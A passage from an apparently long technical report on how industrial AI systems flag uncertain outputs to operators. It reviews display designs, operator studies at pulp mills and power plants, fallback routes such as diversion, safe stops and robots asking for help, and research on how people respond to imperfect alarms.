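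Self-validating sensors, which the University of Oxford engineers Manus Henry and David Clarke described in 1993, also quantify the uncertainty. Each sensor sends its best estimate, an uncertainty in the same units, and a status. If gas bubbles disturb a flow meter, for example, the meter can correct the reading, widen the uncertainty from perhaps 0.2% to 2%, and change the status from "clear" to "blurred". When the live signal is no longer usable, the sensor estimates the value from its recent history and marks it "dazzled" if the problem looks temporary or "blind" if it looks permanent.

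An ensemble of networks produces nearly the same outputs, with the average forecast as the estimate and the spread of the forecasts as part of the uncertainty. But a sensor's designers know its common physical faults and can work out how much error each one adds, while there is no such list of faults for an ensemble.

### A measure of the operator's surprise

*Surprisedness*, a March 2022 discussion paper from ZVEI, the German association of electrical and digital manufacturers, proposes a machine-readable signal that the operator would send to the AI system, rather than the other way around. The signal would express the operator's surprise at the system's output, not how unfamiliar an input is to the model.

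ZVEI's argument starts from psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. People make most decisions instinctively and switch to deliberate thinking when something unexpected happens. An operator who is surprised by an AI system's suggestion will want to know what data it is based on and what the system's limits are. ZVEI wants the system to register the level of surprise and start a dialogue in which the operator can confirm, reject or change the suggestion.

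The Asset Administration Shell, a standardised digital description of a machine or other asset, would store the data. It can also record people's skills, roles and availability, and one predictive-maintenance demonstrator already uses it to call for human service automatically.

The proposal has no scale for surprise and no method of measuring it. The simplest version would be a button marked "unexpected". This could help detect concept drift, which input checks miss, because an experienced operator may notice that the forecasts have become odd. But a wrong answer is unlikely to surprise anyone if it is plausible. If the model labels a crack "scratch", the label will look right to an operator who only glances at the thin dark line. New employees may also find correct outputs surprising. ZVEI expects surprise to depend on the person and suggests recording each user's "personal, social and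 cultural background", which many plants would find hard to justify to their staff.

### What each display leaves to the operator

The table compares seven ways of showing that an output is doubtful.

| Display | Example | What the operator must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | a yellow light beside the casting | how likely the warning is to be true, what is wrong, what to do |
| Traffic light | amber | what the limits between the colours are, and whether amber calls for action |
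| Percentage | "scratch, 62%" | what the number measures, and how high it has to be |
| Forecast band or blur | shading around a curve | how often the result falls outside, and whether any value inside would do harm |
| "Undecided" label | no class given | whether the part is borderline or strange, and the class itself |
| Similar past cases | five earlier castings or trends | how similar they really are |
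| Stated reason | "image darker than usual" | whether the reason is correct |

A single lamp is the quickest indicator to read. The casting station's detector raised 244 flags per shift, 45 of them true, and a lamp would look the same for all 244. A traffic light can separate strong warnings from weak ones. This makes it a simple likelihood alarm, which researchers have compared with single lamps in experiments. But an operator who doesn't know where the engineers set the limits can't tell whether amber means one chance in five or one in fifty.

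Percentages look more exact than they are. "Scratch, 62%" could be a raw softmax share, a calibrated probability that the label is right, or the average of an ensemble. Even when the definition is clear, the operator needs to know the threshold for acting. In the earlier cost example it was 95%, which an operator couldn't tell from a display of 94%. Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, cite research in which even well-educated adults had trouble with simple probability questions. Labels such as "low uncertainty" avoid numbers but can also mislead.

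A band around a forecast shows the uncertainty in terms of the quantity the operator controls. Suppose the forecast kappa number is 30, with a 90% band from 27.6 to 32.4, and the mill wants a value between 27 and 32. The operator can see that the only risk within the band is of ending up too high, which "90% confidence" alone would not show. Some readers will take the edges of the band as limits that the true value can't cross, although one result in ten falls outside them. A blurred band avoids this mistake because it has no edges, but operators can't read a limit from it.

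An "undecided" label protects the operator from a wrong answer by withholding the answer. Two separate labels would be more useful, because an operator can check a scratch at the tolerance limit with a depth gauge but needs an engineer to assess an unfamiliar crack. A station that already computes a confidence score and a novelty score could show "borderline" for the scratch and "not recognised" for the crack with almost no extra work.

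Past cases and reasons take longer to read, but they give the operator a starting point for diagnosis. Reasons are hard to get right, because a message such as "dirty lens" needs evidence beyond a high novelty score, such as 30 flags in a row. The acetone-plant monitor gives a more modest kind of reason by ranking suspect sensors, which shows where the deviation is and leaves the diagnosis to the operator.

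### Permanent displays and displays on demand

Power-plant operators in the EXPLAIN Project tried a dashboard that explained unusual sensor readings, and they preferred to open it when needed rather than have it always in view. They wanted the AI system only to alert them and to leave the final judgement to them. According to the project's guidebook, putting explanations inside the normal process display helps operators relate them to what the process is doing. A separate display makes operators less likely to confuse an explanation with the state of the process, but it competes for their attention.

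The flag has to appear without a click, because operators would otherwise have to suspect the model before asking about it. Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) spent about half a day in a control room at the pulp producer Södra Cell for *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, written with the automation company ABB. The operators acted mainly in response to alarms, and between alarms they mostly talked while keeping a general eye on the screens. In such a room, a confidence gauge could fall from 80% to 42% without anyone noticing. Sounding an alarm for every change would not help much, though, since the operators cleared most of that day's alarms without having to correct anything.

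It seems sensible to show the operator a brief flag and keep the explanation one click away. At a station where a new casting arrives every three seconds, though, the operator has no time even for that click while the line is running. The station could show just a light or a short label, and the marked-up image and similar past castings could appear at the bench where someone reviews the flagged parts.

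### What operators in the EXPLAIN project made of the displays

Few researchers have tested displays like these with the people who run plants. The studies below had only four to 14 participants in each test, apart from the EXPLAIN guidebook, whose summaries give no participant numbers. They mostly recorded what people thought of a prototype and how they interpreted it, and none tracked the decisions operators made with it in live production.

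During the EXPLAIN project, which ran from 2022 to 2025, ABB designed a dashboard for a mining company's flotation process, which uses air bubbles to separate valuable minerals from waste rock. The dashboard showed the forecast with an uncertainty band, current sensor trends, a choice of forecasting models and similar situations from the past. Some participants understood the uncertainty band better than others. They found the sensor overview more useful than the list of models. They also valued seeing what had worked in similar situations, but found the old trends confusing when the dashboard drew them over the current data.

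In the electronics case, which involved camera inspection, users found a plot of the images helpful for spotting those unlike the training data. Each image is a point, with similar images close together. The plot shows the feature distances described earlier, so a person can see whether a strange image is alone or belongs to a new cluster, such as a batch from a new supplier. It shares the weaknesses of those distances, and because it reduces hundreds of features to two dimensions, it can also put an unfamiliar part in the middle of a familiar cluster. The plot suits an engineer or inspector reviewing a day's images better than someone judging one part in a few seconds.

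The same users appreciated a heat map of the pixels that mattered most, shown with a picture of a correct component. They suggested that an explanation that made no sense could be a sign that the model had misread the image. At the power plant, operators rated the ranking of contributing sensors as the most helpful feature because it would guide a colleague in the field to a fault.

Comparison with the past also did well in a pulp-mill study by Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*. The researchers first observed and interviewed ten control-room operators at two Swedish mills. When a value drifted, the operators plotted related readings going back up to eight hours. If that didn't reveal the cause, they searched for a similar episode weeks, months or even a year earlier and looked at what had worked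 then.

The prototype automated that search. The team set a target range of 27 to 32 for the kappa number, and the software searched past records for the five closest situations in which kappa was within that range. Operators could then plot readings from the current situation and an earlier one in the same chart, and a second panel showed how much weight the model gave each sensor. Both panels showed details only when the operator clicked on or hovered over them.

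Five operators from one plant tried the prototype in February 2024. Nearly all used the comparison chart extensively, and four said that the past cases and sensor weights together gave them the best understanding of the forecast. Some were dissatisfied when the old readings didn't exactly match the current ones. They needed more context to judge how similar two situations were, such as the date, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and what else was happening at the time. The prototype also showed some sensors under the wrong names. Zhang and colleagues discovered this too late to correct it, so the operators could not test the prototype's advice properly.

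The search always returns five cases, even when they match poorly. When an input is unfamiliar, even the closest past case may be far from it, and this distance is similar to the nearest-neighbour novelty score described earlier. Showing the distance beside each case would give operators part of the context they asked for and warn them when the plant has no close precedent for the current situation.

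The EXPLAIN study *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined how 14 control-room operators, eight from mining and six from pulp production, used the explanations in a forecasting dashboard and what they thought of them. One panel showed how often the key value would lie within each of several intervals. After the operators had explored the dashboard, the researchers covered a new forecast with a piece of paper and asked them to predict it from the explanations alone.

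Only four operators relied on the explanations. The others predicted where the process was heading from the sensors they normally watch. (The paper reports groups of seven and six people for this test, which doesn't match its list of participants.) In the mining case, all eight operators struggled to find what they needed, and the dashboard lacked sensors they normally use. The test took place outside the control room for safety reasons, and none of the operators had seen the dashboard before, so they might have used it more with practice. Still, Brorsson and colleagues showed that people can discuss an explanation with a researcher and then ignore it when they make a prediction.

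### A blurred forecast with 42% confidence

Ljungberg and Kjellberg built on the EXPLAIN project because operators had often found its uncertainty displays hard to interpret. They chose a decision that operators at Holmen's Braviken paper mill make regularly: when to start bleaching for a brighter grade of pulp. The bleached pulp gradually replaces the old pulp in the storage towers. According to the mill's fixed table, this takes from 3 hours, when the towers are at 40% on the mill's volume scale, to 14 hours at 190%. Starting too early wastes bleaching chemicals, but operators deliberately do so because starting too late can leave the mill with paper too dark to sell. A good forecast of when the brightness will rise would let them cut that margin.

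Six Braviken operators took part in online interviews of 20 to 30 minutes. The mill did not allow recordings, so the results come from notes. None of the six used a predictive system. Experienced operators often used their own judgement instead of following the table, while those with a few years' experience or less tended to follow it and ask a colleague or the shift leader when in doubt. At Södra Cell, Ljungberg and Kjellberg observed one operator, with two years' experience, who said the mill had removed an earlier predictive system because its forecasts were inaccurate.

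Several of the interviewed operators wanted to know how certain a forecast was. They also wanted to see which process values the model used, so they could check whether it relied on the same things they did. They disagreed about whether seeing the model's past record would help. One would take the forecasts "with a pinch of salt" without seeing it, while another thought it would give a false sense of security because conditions keep changing.

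The prototype, which used invented data, showed the brightness forecast as a line surrounded by a blue blur. A gauge and a number beside it showed the model's confidence, which read "42% moderate confidence" in the version operators tested. Cards along the top showed the process values behind the forecast, and small icons opened explanations of what the confidence meant and why the model was uncertain. A second screen compared earlier forecasts with the actual results. Operators could also adjust an input, such as the volume of pulp, and see how the forecast changed.

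The choice of a blur is debatable. The thesis cites a study by Karagappa and colleagues of forecasts on public epidemic dashboards, in which overlapping bands, blur and circular symbols did best and coloured markers did worst. In a follow-up comparison of the top three, circular symbols did best. Ljungberg and Kjellberg chose the blur partly because they judged it more intuitive.

Four operators from a different Braviken shift evaluated the prototype in person. Most read the blur as intended. One described it as the margin within which the outcome may fall, but another did not understand what the colours around the curve meant. One preferred both the curve and the percentage.

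Most of the operators took the 42% to be the probability that the forecast would match the actual outcome. Ljungberg and Kjellberg count this reading as correct, but it leaves out how close the match has to be. A brightness curve can only match the outcome within some tolerance, such as one unit of brightness or half an hour, and the number means little until the display states that tolerance. The operators seem to have noticed this gap. One said that the number wasn't very informative without context, and they wanted to know whether the forecast was within an acceptable range of the target brightness. Ljungberg and Kjellberg later added the desired outcome to the screen and explained the confidence figure more fully.

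The operators also wanted to know what caused the uncertainty. It could be a lack of data, seasonal variation in the wood or badly calibrated sensors, and each calls for a different response. One operator doubted the whole system because the mill's sensors were seldom calibrated and the model would only produce more data from them. Another considered even a forecast with 42% confidence more reliable than the current manual method, but the data was invented, so there was no way to check this.

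All four valued the comparison of past forecasts with actual results, and most saw it as the main basis for trusting the system over time. One called it the most helpful feature because it would help in adjusting the mill's bleaching table. The operators now find it very difficult to look up past decisions and their results, so the screen would meet a need that has little to do with AI.

The four operators then rated the display on a standard acceptance scale from −2 to +2. It scored 0.9 for usefulness and 1.0 for satisfaction. Ljungberg and Kjellberg had added three questions on whether the display was reliable, clear and easy to understand, and these averaged 0.67. One operator gave negative ratings on all three parts, so the averages are a poor guide to any individual operator's opinion.

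Ljungberg and Kjellberg acknowledge the other limits. Most participants said little when asked to think aloud, and several had more questions about AI in general than about the display. Three of the four had more than 20 years' experience, so the test provides little evidence about newcomers. No batch of pulp was at stake, and an operator who calls a blur intuitive in a meeting room might still start bleaching early out of habit during production.

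### Cost estimates with and without an indicator

Fröhlich and colleagues compared what the same people did with and without an indicator. The ten participants had worked in the industry for an average of 11 years and were experts in digital construction tools, not machine operators. Each saw a dashboard for the renovation of a seven-storey building, which showed the costs so far and optimistic, moderate and pessimistic projections. They estimated the cost of a project phase and rated their confidence in the estimate from 1 to 5.

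Everyone did this six times, with data of high, mixed and low reliability, each with and without indicators. The indicators were a summary score and a separate score for each cost figure. A pop-up explained how the software had derived a score from who or what supplied the data, how recent the data were, and whether the supplier faced a contractual penalty.

Without indicators, six of the ten participants could not give an estimate, and the other four chose the moderate projection. With indicators, two could not give an estimate, four always chose the moderate projection, and four changed their choice according to the reliability shown. One participant called the moderate projection a "Solomonic decision", and several said they lacked basic information such as progress on the building site.

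Average confidence rose from 1.6 to 2.4, which is still low, and the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The difference was clearer when the data were highly reliable (p = 0.039). Participants also rated the version with indicators as more useful (3.8 vs. 2.7 out of 5) and more reliable and competent (3.6 vs. 2.3). These were the only two of the questionnaire's 11 comparisons with p-values below 0.05. Even if the indicators had made no difference, there would have been a 43% chance of at least one such result, assuming the comparisons were independent.

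Fröhlich and colleagues recommend combining a simple signal, such as a traffic light, with more detailed scores and an explanation. Their results support the idea that an indicator makes people more willing to commit themselves. It is less clear whether it should, because the study measured strategies and confidence but not whether the estimates were right. An indicator that marks data as unreliable ought to lower confidence, but in the individual ratings, average confidence was 2.2 when the data were unreliable and the dashboard showed it, compared with 1.8 when the dashboard gave no indication. With ten people, that difference may be chance.

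## What the plant does with a flagged case

A flag helps only if the response to it finishes in time:

time to raise the flag + time to respond + time for the response to take effect < time until harm

At the casting station, a defective casting does harm when it reaches a customer. That may be weeks away, but the plant has that time to act only if something takes the casting off the belt within seconds. In the pulp digester, an adjustment takes several hours to work, so a flag on a forecast for two hours ahead comes too late to correct that pulp. A robot arm moving towards someone's hand may leave less than a second to respond. The table lists six common routes with typical times.

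| Route | What happens | Time it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | an ejector pushes the part into a side bin | until the part passes the ejector, often a second or two |
| Second look | a person inspects the part or checks the reading | until the part leaves the plant, once it is off the line |
| "Undecided" result | the part's record stays open until someone completes it | until the batch ships |
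| Conventional controller | fixed rules take over from the model | minutes or hours, depending on the process |
| Safe stop | the machine stops in a position that endangers nobody | a fraction of a second |
| Request for help | the robot waits while a person chooses its next move | seconds or minutes of lost production |

### Fast lines need somewhere to put the part

If an operator needs 30 seconds to judge a casting, ten more go past in the meantime. The station therefore has to divert the flagged casting to a bench beside the line, where someone can inspect it. On a line that fills ten bottles a second, with an ejector 20 bottles past the camera, the software has two seconds to take the picture, run the model, compute the novelty score and trigger the ejector, which is too little time for a person to take part in the decision.

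A diverted casting also needs to be recorded as "undecided" so that the plant's software doesn't count it as good. Somebody has to be responsible for closing that record. Otherwise a batch waits in the warehouse for one missing verdict, or a hurried employee marks every open record as good.

Stopping the machine is the simplest response to program, but it isn't always safe. A conveyor can stop without causing harm, but the contents of a digester keep reacting after the pumps stop. Near a robot, the flag would have to stop the arm without waiting for a person to respond. The hand-detection system described earlier is fast enough to do this, but it flagged too few blurred hands for a plant to rely on its flag alone.

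Review queues can overflow quickly. The casting station's 244 flags per shift take one person about two hours to review. If the ageing lamp raises the flagged share to 15%, about 1,500 castings need twelve and a half hours of review in an eight-hour shift. Even if someone reviews without a break, a side bin for 40 castings fills in about 36 minutes. The plant then has to stop the line, find a second reviewer or let flagged castings through. Letting them through disables the warning while the camera has a fault.

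When the flag rate jumps suddenly, the plant should have maintenance check the camera instead of sending more castings to the bench. After maintenance replaces a failing lamp, the station can photograph the diverted castings again, and most should pass without manual inspection.

### Slow processes can return to fixed rules

A cooling plant reacts over minutes, which leaves time to check a decision before carrying it out. Google introduced a model for its data centres in 2016 that only recommended settings, but the operators found that carrying them out took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe its successor, which controlled the cooling directly:

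1. Every five minutes, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
4. From the rest, it chooses the actions that use the least energy within safety limits set by the operators.
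5. A local control system at the data centre checks the chosen actions against its own limits, then carries them out.

If the AI system breaks a safety limit, control switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time and return the plant to its conventional rules. Energy savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months, even though Google had restricted the range of settings the system could use.

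The controller discards low-confidence options without showing the operator a flag. This works because many settings are acceptable, and the second-best one uses only a little more energy. A casting model that classifies parts as "good" or "scratch" has no harmless second choice. The design also depends on the confidence estimate. If the networks wrongly assign high confidence to an action, it passes the third step, and the local check stops it only if it breaks a fixed limit. A wasteful but permitted setting therefore goes ahead. Later controllers for chillers in two large commercial facilities also combined learning with fixed constraints, each using an ensemble of networks and a separate safety module.

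The pulp mill could treat a flagged forecast in much the same way. The operator would ignore the predicted kappa number, run the digester by the mill's usual rules and send a sample to the laboratory. But if the model forecasts three hours ahead and an adjustment takes four hours to have an effect, the operator will always take over too late, however good the detector is. The mill would then need a longer forecast, or a rule that keeps the process further from its limits whenever the model is in use.

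The switch can disturb the process. A standby controller that starts from its own last setting may suddenly open a valve that the model had nearly closed. To prevent this, engineers make the standby controller continuously track the actual valve position, so that it starts from there when it takes over. Gamble and Gao report that Google's system also included a smooth transfer.

They list the return to fixed rules among the system's safeguards but report no tests of it. A fallback can fail for reasons that nobody notices while the model is controlling the plant. If a faulty temperature sensor caused the flag, the conventional controller may be reading the same sensor. The model may also have moved the plant to a state that rarely occurred under the old rules. One Google operator was amazed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal. Past experience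 with the rules doesn't cover returning to them from such a state.

A plant can test its fallback by switching to it at a quiet time, from several operating states, and recording what happens.

### Robots that call a person

A picking robot can usually wait, because a part in a bin stays where it is. Plus One Robotics sells a system in which the robot works alone until its confidence falls below a threshold, then calls a remote supervisor known as a crew chief. According to Robotics 24/7, the crew chief sees what the robot sees and tells it what to do. In an example from Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, the crew chief hears a beep, sees a picture of an empty blue tote and clicks "Empty". Amazon's Vulcan robot can handle about 75% of the types of item in the company's warehouses and can call a person on site to take over the others.

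Plus One Robotics' product page, *Yonder*, says that crew chiefs resolve problems "within seconds" but gives no measurements. Resolution time determines how many robots one person can serve. Suppose each robot fails 18 times an hour, as in the earlier bin-picking example, and each request takes ten seconds. One robot then needs three minutes of help an hour, and ten robots keep a crew chief busy half the time. If new packaging doubles their failures, the crew chief has no spare time and the robots start to queue.

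With only a confidence threshold, the person also doesn't know what the options are. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to turn uncertainty into a short list of options. A language model proposes four next steps for the robot, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. The software then removes the unlikely options, using a cut-off calculated from 400 labelled examples. If one option is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, a person chooses.

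In a test with a robot arm sorting toy food, Ren's team set a target of 75% success. The robot completed 74% of trials correctly, compared with 38% when it never requested help, but it needed help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. In a separate kitchen task, replacing the language model with a weaker one left the share of correct plans at 87% but raised the help rate from 67% to 86%. The method reaches its target with a weaker model by giving people more work, so a plant should check the help rate as well as the success rate.

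The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped the second assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their robot generates ten possible movements, a network predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. Conformal prediction then selects from a list of these descriptions plus "none of the above". If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question, such as which of two holes the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over and demonstrates the movement with a hand controller.

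This distinguishes an ambiguous instruction from a task the robot cannot do, and only the second needs the more expensive kind of help. The table compares the method with two others by the share of each run's steps that needed a person, averaged over all runs.

| When a person steps in | Placing a cup | Inserting a block | Simulated nut and peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| no predicted result fits the task, or the instruction is unclear | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
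| a watching person sees a problem | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| an ensemble of networks disagrees | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The ensemble called for help most often. Its networks may disagree about how to grip a cup even when every grip would work, so disagreement is a less reliable sign of trouble when a task has many right answers. The comparison isn't entirely even. Yuan and colleagues counted a question as a single step, which favours their method, but they didn't count the time the person spent watching.

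The team used the demonstrations to train a small network that corrects the robot's movements. Success with ambiguous instructions then rose by 15 percentage points in each of the two real tasks, or three more successes in 20 trials. They recalibrated the system afterwards because the old cut-off had been set for a robot that moved differently.

Conformal prediction has worked less well for models that turn images and instructions directly into long sequences of movement. *INSIGHT* (2025) found it useful mainly as a baseline for such a model. A second network that tracked changes in uncertainty over time produced more reliable requests for help, especially when its training data had detailed labels.

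A robot can also ask for help when help won't achieve much. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a system to weigh whether the robot would make progress alone and whether a person's help was likely to work. Twenty people each supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking images of objects it had found. They worked with no alerts, with the learned alerts and with alerts from a fixed rule. The rule raised an alert when the robot had moved less than four centimetres in over 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for ten seconds.

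The learned system raised 10.7 alerts per ten-minute session, compared with 17.0 for the fixed rule. A larger share of its alerts led to progress (63% vs. 47%), the robot explored more ground (678 vs. 596 square metres), and participants rated their workload lower. Recovery after an alert took 11 seconds instead of 14, but that difference could be due to chance. Most participants were novices. A stuck robot outdoors delays nobody else, but in a factory cell that feeds an assembly line, waiting 12 seconds before raising an alert could stop the next station.

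### Putting reviewed cases back into the model

Each review produces a label that the plant has already paid for and can use to retrain the model. Flags also help the plant decide when retraining is worthwhile, as in the welding simulation by Hahn and colleagues.

The metal-parts inspectors in the BowTie study used to view each image in one program and record their decision in a spreadsheet, which did not preserve where the defect was. Szklarzewski and colleagues replaced this with a single system that works as follows:

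1. An anomaly detector produces a heat map of suspicious areas.
2. A segmentation model, which finds the outlines of objects in images, draws a sharper boundary around each area.
3. The inspector accepts, rejects or adjusts the boundary.
4. The inspector separately confirms the verdict on the whole image.
5. The system stores the verdict and the accepted outlines for later retraining.

Keeping the two decisions apart lets an inspector reject a badly placed outline and still reject the part. Trainees can also compare their decisions with expert-reviewed cases. The system was in initial testing with inspectors when the paper appeared, and the team had not yet measured whether it saves time or makes verdicts more consistent.

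*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) puts the time to correct a model by retraining in regulated manufacturing at weeks to months, including new validation. The paper describes a way for a quality engineer to correct PatchCore without retraining. PatchCore compares patches of an image with stored patches of good parts. If the engineer marks a flagged image as normal, the software adds only those of its patches that are further from the stored ones than a typical normal patch, since the others would be duplicates. The change takes effect at once.

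The team tested this on 15 products and materials from a public collection, starting with detectors trained on only ten images of good items. The table shows how often five of these detectors scored a defective item higher than a good one, measured on images not used in the corrections.

| Product | Before corrections | After corrections | Average reviews | Full training set, no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
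| Metal nut | 68% | 93% | 42 | 90% |
| Toothbrush | 73% | 90% | 12 | 83% |
| Zipper | 75% | 86% | 44 | 88% |
| Capsule | 56% | 70% | 80 | 94% |
| Screw | 47% | 67% | 90 | 87% |

Corrections significantly improved 12 of the 15 detectors and significantly harmed none. With a full training set, only four improved significantly and the metal grid detector got worse, so the method is most attractive for a new line with few images. Without the duplicate filter, four detectors got significantly worse. Their scores on the reviewed images still rose because the software had stored patches from those images. A plant therefore has to judge the corrections on images it hasn't used to make them.

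Marking a missed defect caused the software to delete the five stored patches closest to the defect's most unusual patch, but this did not improve detection of toothbrush defects. A second store for defect patches made detection much worse on two of the three products tested.

The review counts are probably too low for a real plant. Abbas and colleagues simulated the engineer with the collection's labels and showed it only the detector's mistakes. A real engineer has to review every alarm, because they don't know in advance which ones are false. The detector's threshold also flags about one normal image in ten. At the casting station, that would mean roughly 1,000 false alarms a shift, which would take almost 17 hours to review at the team's assumed rate of one minute per image.

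The simulated engineer was also always right. One wrong "normal" verdict can add as many as 784 patches from a defective part to the detector's store. That is about 6.5% of a store at its limit of 12,000 patches, but a detector built from ten images starts with only 78. The filter offers little protection because it passes patches that look new, and the defect's patches are the most likely to look new. The detector may then accept every similar defect without raising a flag that would prompt anyone to reconsider.

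The team suggests studying an option that lets the engineer escalate a doubtful case without changing the store. A second person could also confirm each "normal" verdict on an image with a very high score, and the plant could keep dated copies of the store so it can undo mistakes. The method saves time partly by skipping weeks of validation, so a plant should at least run a fixed set of known defects through the detector after each session.

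A correct verdict can also cause trouble if the plant uses stored patches to compute a novelty score for a separate classifier. Suppose an engineer identifies a flagged casting as cracked and adds it to the familiar examples. The next cracked casting raises no flag, but the classifier can still output only "good", "scratch" or "dent", so it mislabels the casting. Engineers should add the crack to the familiar examples only after they have retrained the classifier to recognise it.

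## Whether operators heed the signals

An ejector automatically pushes flagged castings off the belt, but a person still has to inspect them at the bench. Psychologists have studied how people respond to imperfect warnings for decades, mostly with alarms about events such as a faulty product or an approaching aircraft. They distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not acting while it is silent. An operator complies by inspecting a flagged casting carefully and relies on the system by letting unflagged castings pass without inspecting them.

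False alarms mainly weaken compliance, which is operators' willingness to act when an alarm sounds. Researchers call the loss of compliance after many false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Missed events mainly weaken reliance, which is operators' willingness to assume all is well when no alarm sounds, though some studies have found that false alarms weaken reliance too.

### The rational response to an alarm

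The comparison of expected losses that engineers use to set a threshold also gives an operator's best response to an alarm. The share of alarms that are true serves as the probability that something is wrong. Suppose any wrong decision loses 4 points and a check that always reveals the truth loses 1. Operators then lose the fewest points on average by ignoring alarms when fewer than 25% are true, acting on them when more than 75% are true, and checking in between. If they can't check, acting becomes better than ignoring above 50%. A rational operator who can't tell alarms apart treats them all the same way. For example, when 30% are true, ignoring every alarm is right 70% of the time, while acting on a random 30% of them is right only 58% of the time.

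In a plant, missing a problem usually costs far more than checking for one, so checking can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false, as it is at the casting station.

### Ignored alarms

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments that compared the behaviour of 256 students with this standard. The students ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, while an automatic system inspected about six containers of product a minute. When a red light marked a container as faulty, the students had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass. A right decision earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2.

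In every group, the alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The team varied only the share of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. All the students practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the true figures for their system.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. The table shows how they behaved in the second of two 13-minute sessions.

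| Share of alarms that were true | Students | Ignored nearly all alarms | Acted on nearly all alarms | Did some of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 30% | 11 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 12 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 70% or 90% | 21 | 0 | 16 | 5 |

Sixteen students showed an extreme cry-wolf effect and ignored the alarms. When most alarms were false, ignoring them also gave the highest score, and students in the groups with less reliable alarms completed more chemical orders. Another 16 students in those groups acted on some alarms and ignored others, although nothing on the screen distinguished the true ones. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students compromised because they were reluctant to ignore alarms outright.

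Ignoring alarms can therefore be reasonable for the operator but dangerous for the plant. When operators can't check an alarm and missing a real problem would be serious, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond every time. If more than half the alarms are true, the researchers would automate the response, since people act on nearly all such alarms anyway.

The students' beliefs about how often the alarms were true predicted their behaviour better than their trust did. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, analysed what appear to be the same 56 students. The share of alarms a student believed to be true correlated at 0.65 with the share the student acted on, compared with 0.35 for trust. Trust was lowest when half the alarms were true, which made the alarms hardest to predict. The students also overestimated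 the share of true alarms when it was 10% and underestimated it when it was 70% or 90%. A plant could correct such errors by telling operators how many of last month's flags were justified.

Operators may ignore a signal even when it has a good record. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment on road hazards in which participants ignored the warning sounds at both high and low reliability.

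### Checking nearly everything

In the second experiment, Manzey's team let 80 other students check alarms by opening a menu and viewing an image of the container, which always showed whether the alarm was true. Checking took about eight seconds, during which the students couldn't order chemicals.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the groups where 10% or 30% of alarms were true, no student ignored nearly all the alarms, and only two ignored more than half in the second session. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one with 90% true alarms, where students more often acted at once.

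The students' checking differed from the rational pattern in one respect: they checked more often when 10% of alarms were true than when 90% were. Ignoring the alarm in the first case and acting on it in the second are each right nine times out of ten, and both kinds of error lost the same number of points, so the students should have checked equally often in both groups. They accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container but often checked to avoid a 10% risk of passing a faulty one.

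As a result, the students with the least reliable alarms responded most accurately. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, compared with 82% when 70% were true. But checking the alarms took time from their other work. In the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, students completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

The third experiment lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, and its 60 students checked only slightly less often. Extra work had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to open and close valves to replace coolant. They ignored most alarms when 10% were true and acted at once on most when 70% were true, though checking was still the most common response when 30% were true.

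About 18% of the casting station's 244 flags per shift are correct, which is within the range where students usually checked flags. A reviewer with no other duties would probably inspect most of them, but an operator who also has to load parts and clear jams might start skipping checks, even if each one is quick.

Students also checked fewer green lights when they had extra work. In the second experiment, they checked almost none when 98% of green lights were correct and about 40% when 93% were correct. With the additional task, they checked only about 9% when 93% were correct. At the casting station, only five of the 9,756 unflagged castings would be unfamiliar, so operators are unlikely to make the random checks that reveal missed parts unless the plant schedules them.

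In *Operators’ adaptation to imperfect automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) studied reliance on automation in a flight simulation with 65 students. Most of the students monitored engine gauges with the help of an alarm that detected 69%, 75%, 88% or 94% of faults, depending on the group. All four groups detected more faults than students without an alarm. In the group with the least reliable alarm, this improvement came with more effort and worse relative performance in another task. The paper also cites a combined analysis of 22 studies, which estimated that an aid becomes worse than none below about 70% reliability.

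### A quality-control aid that students underused

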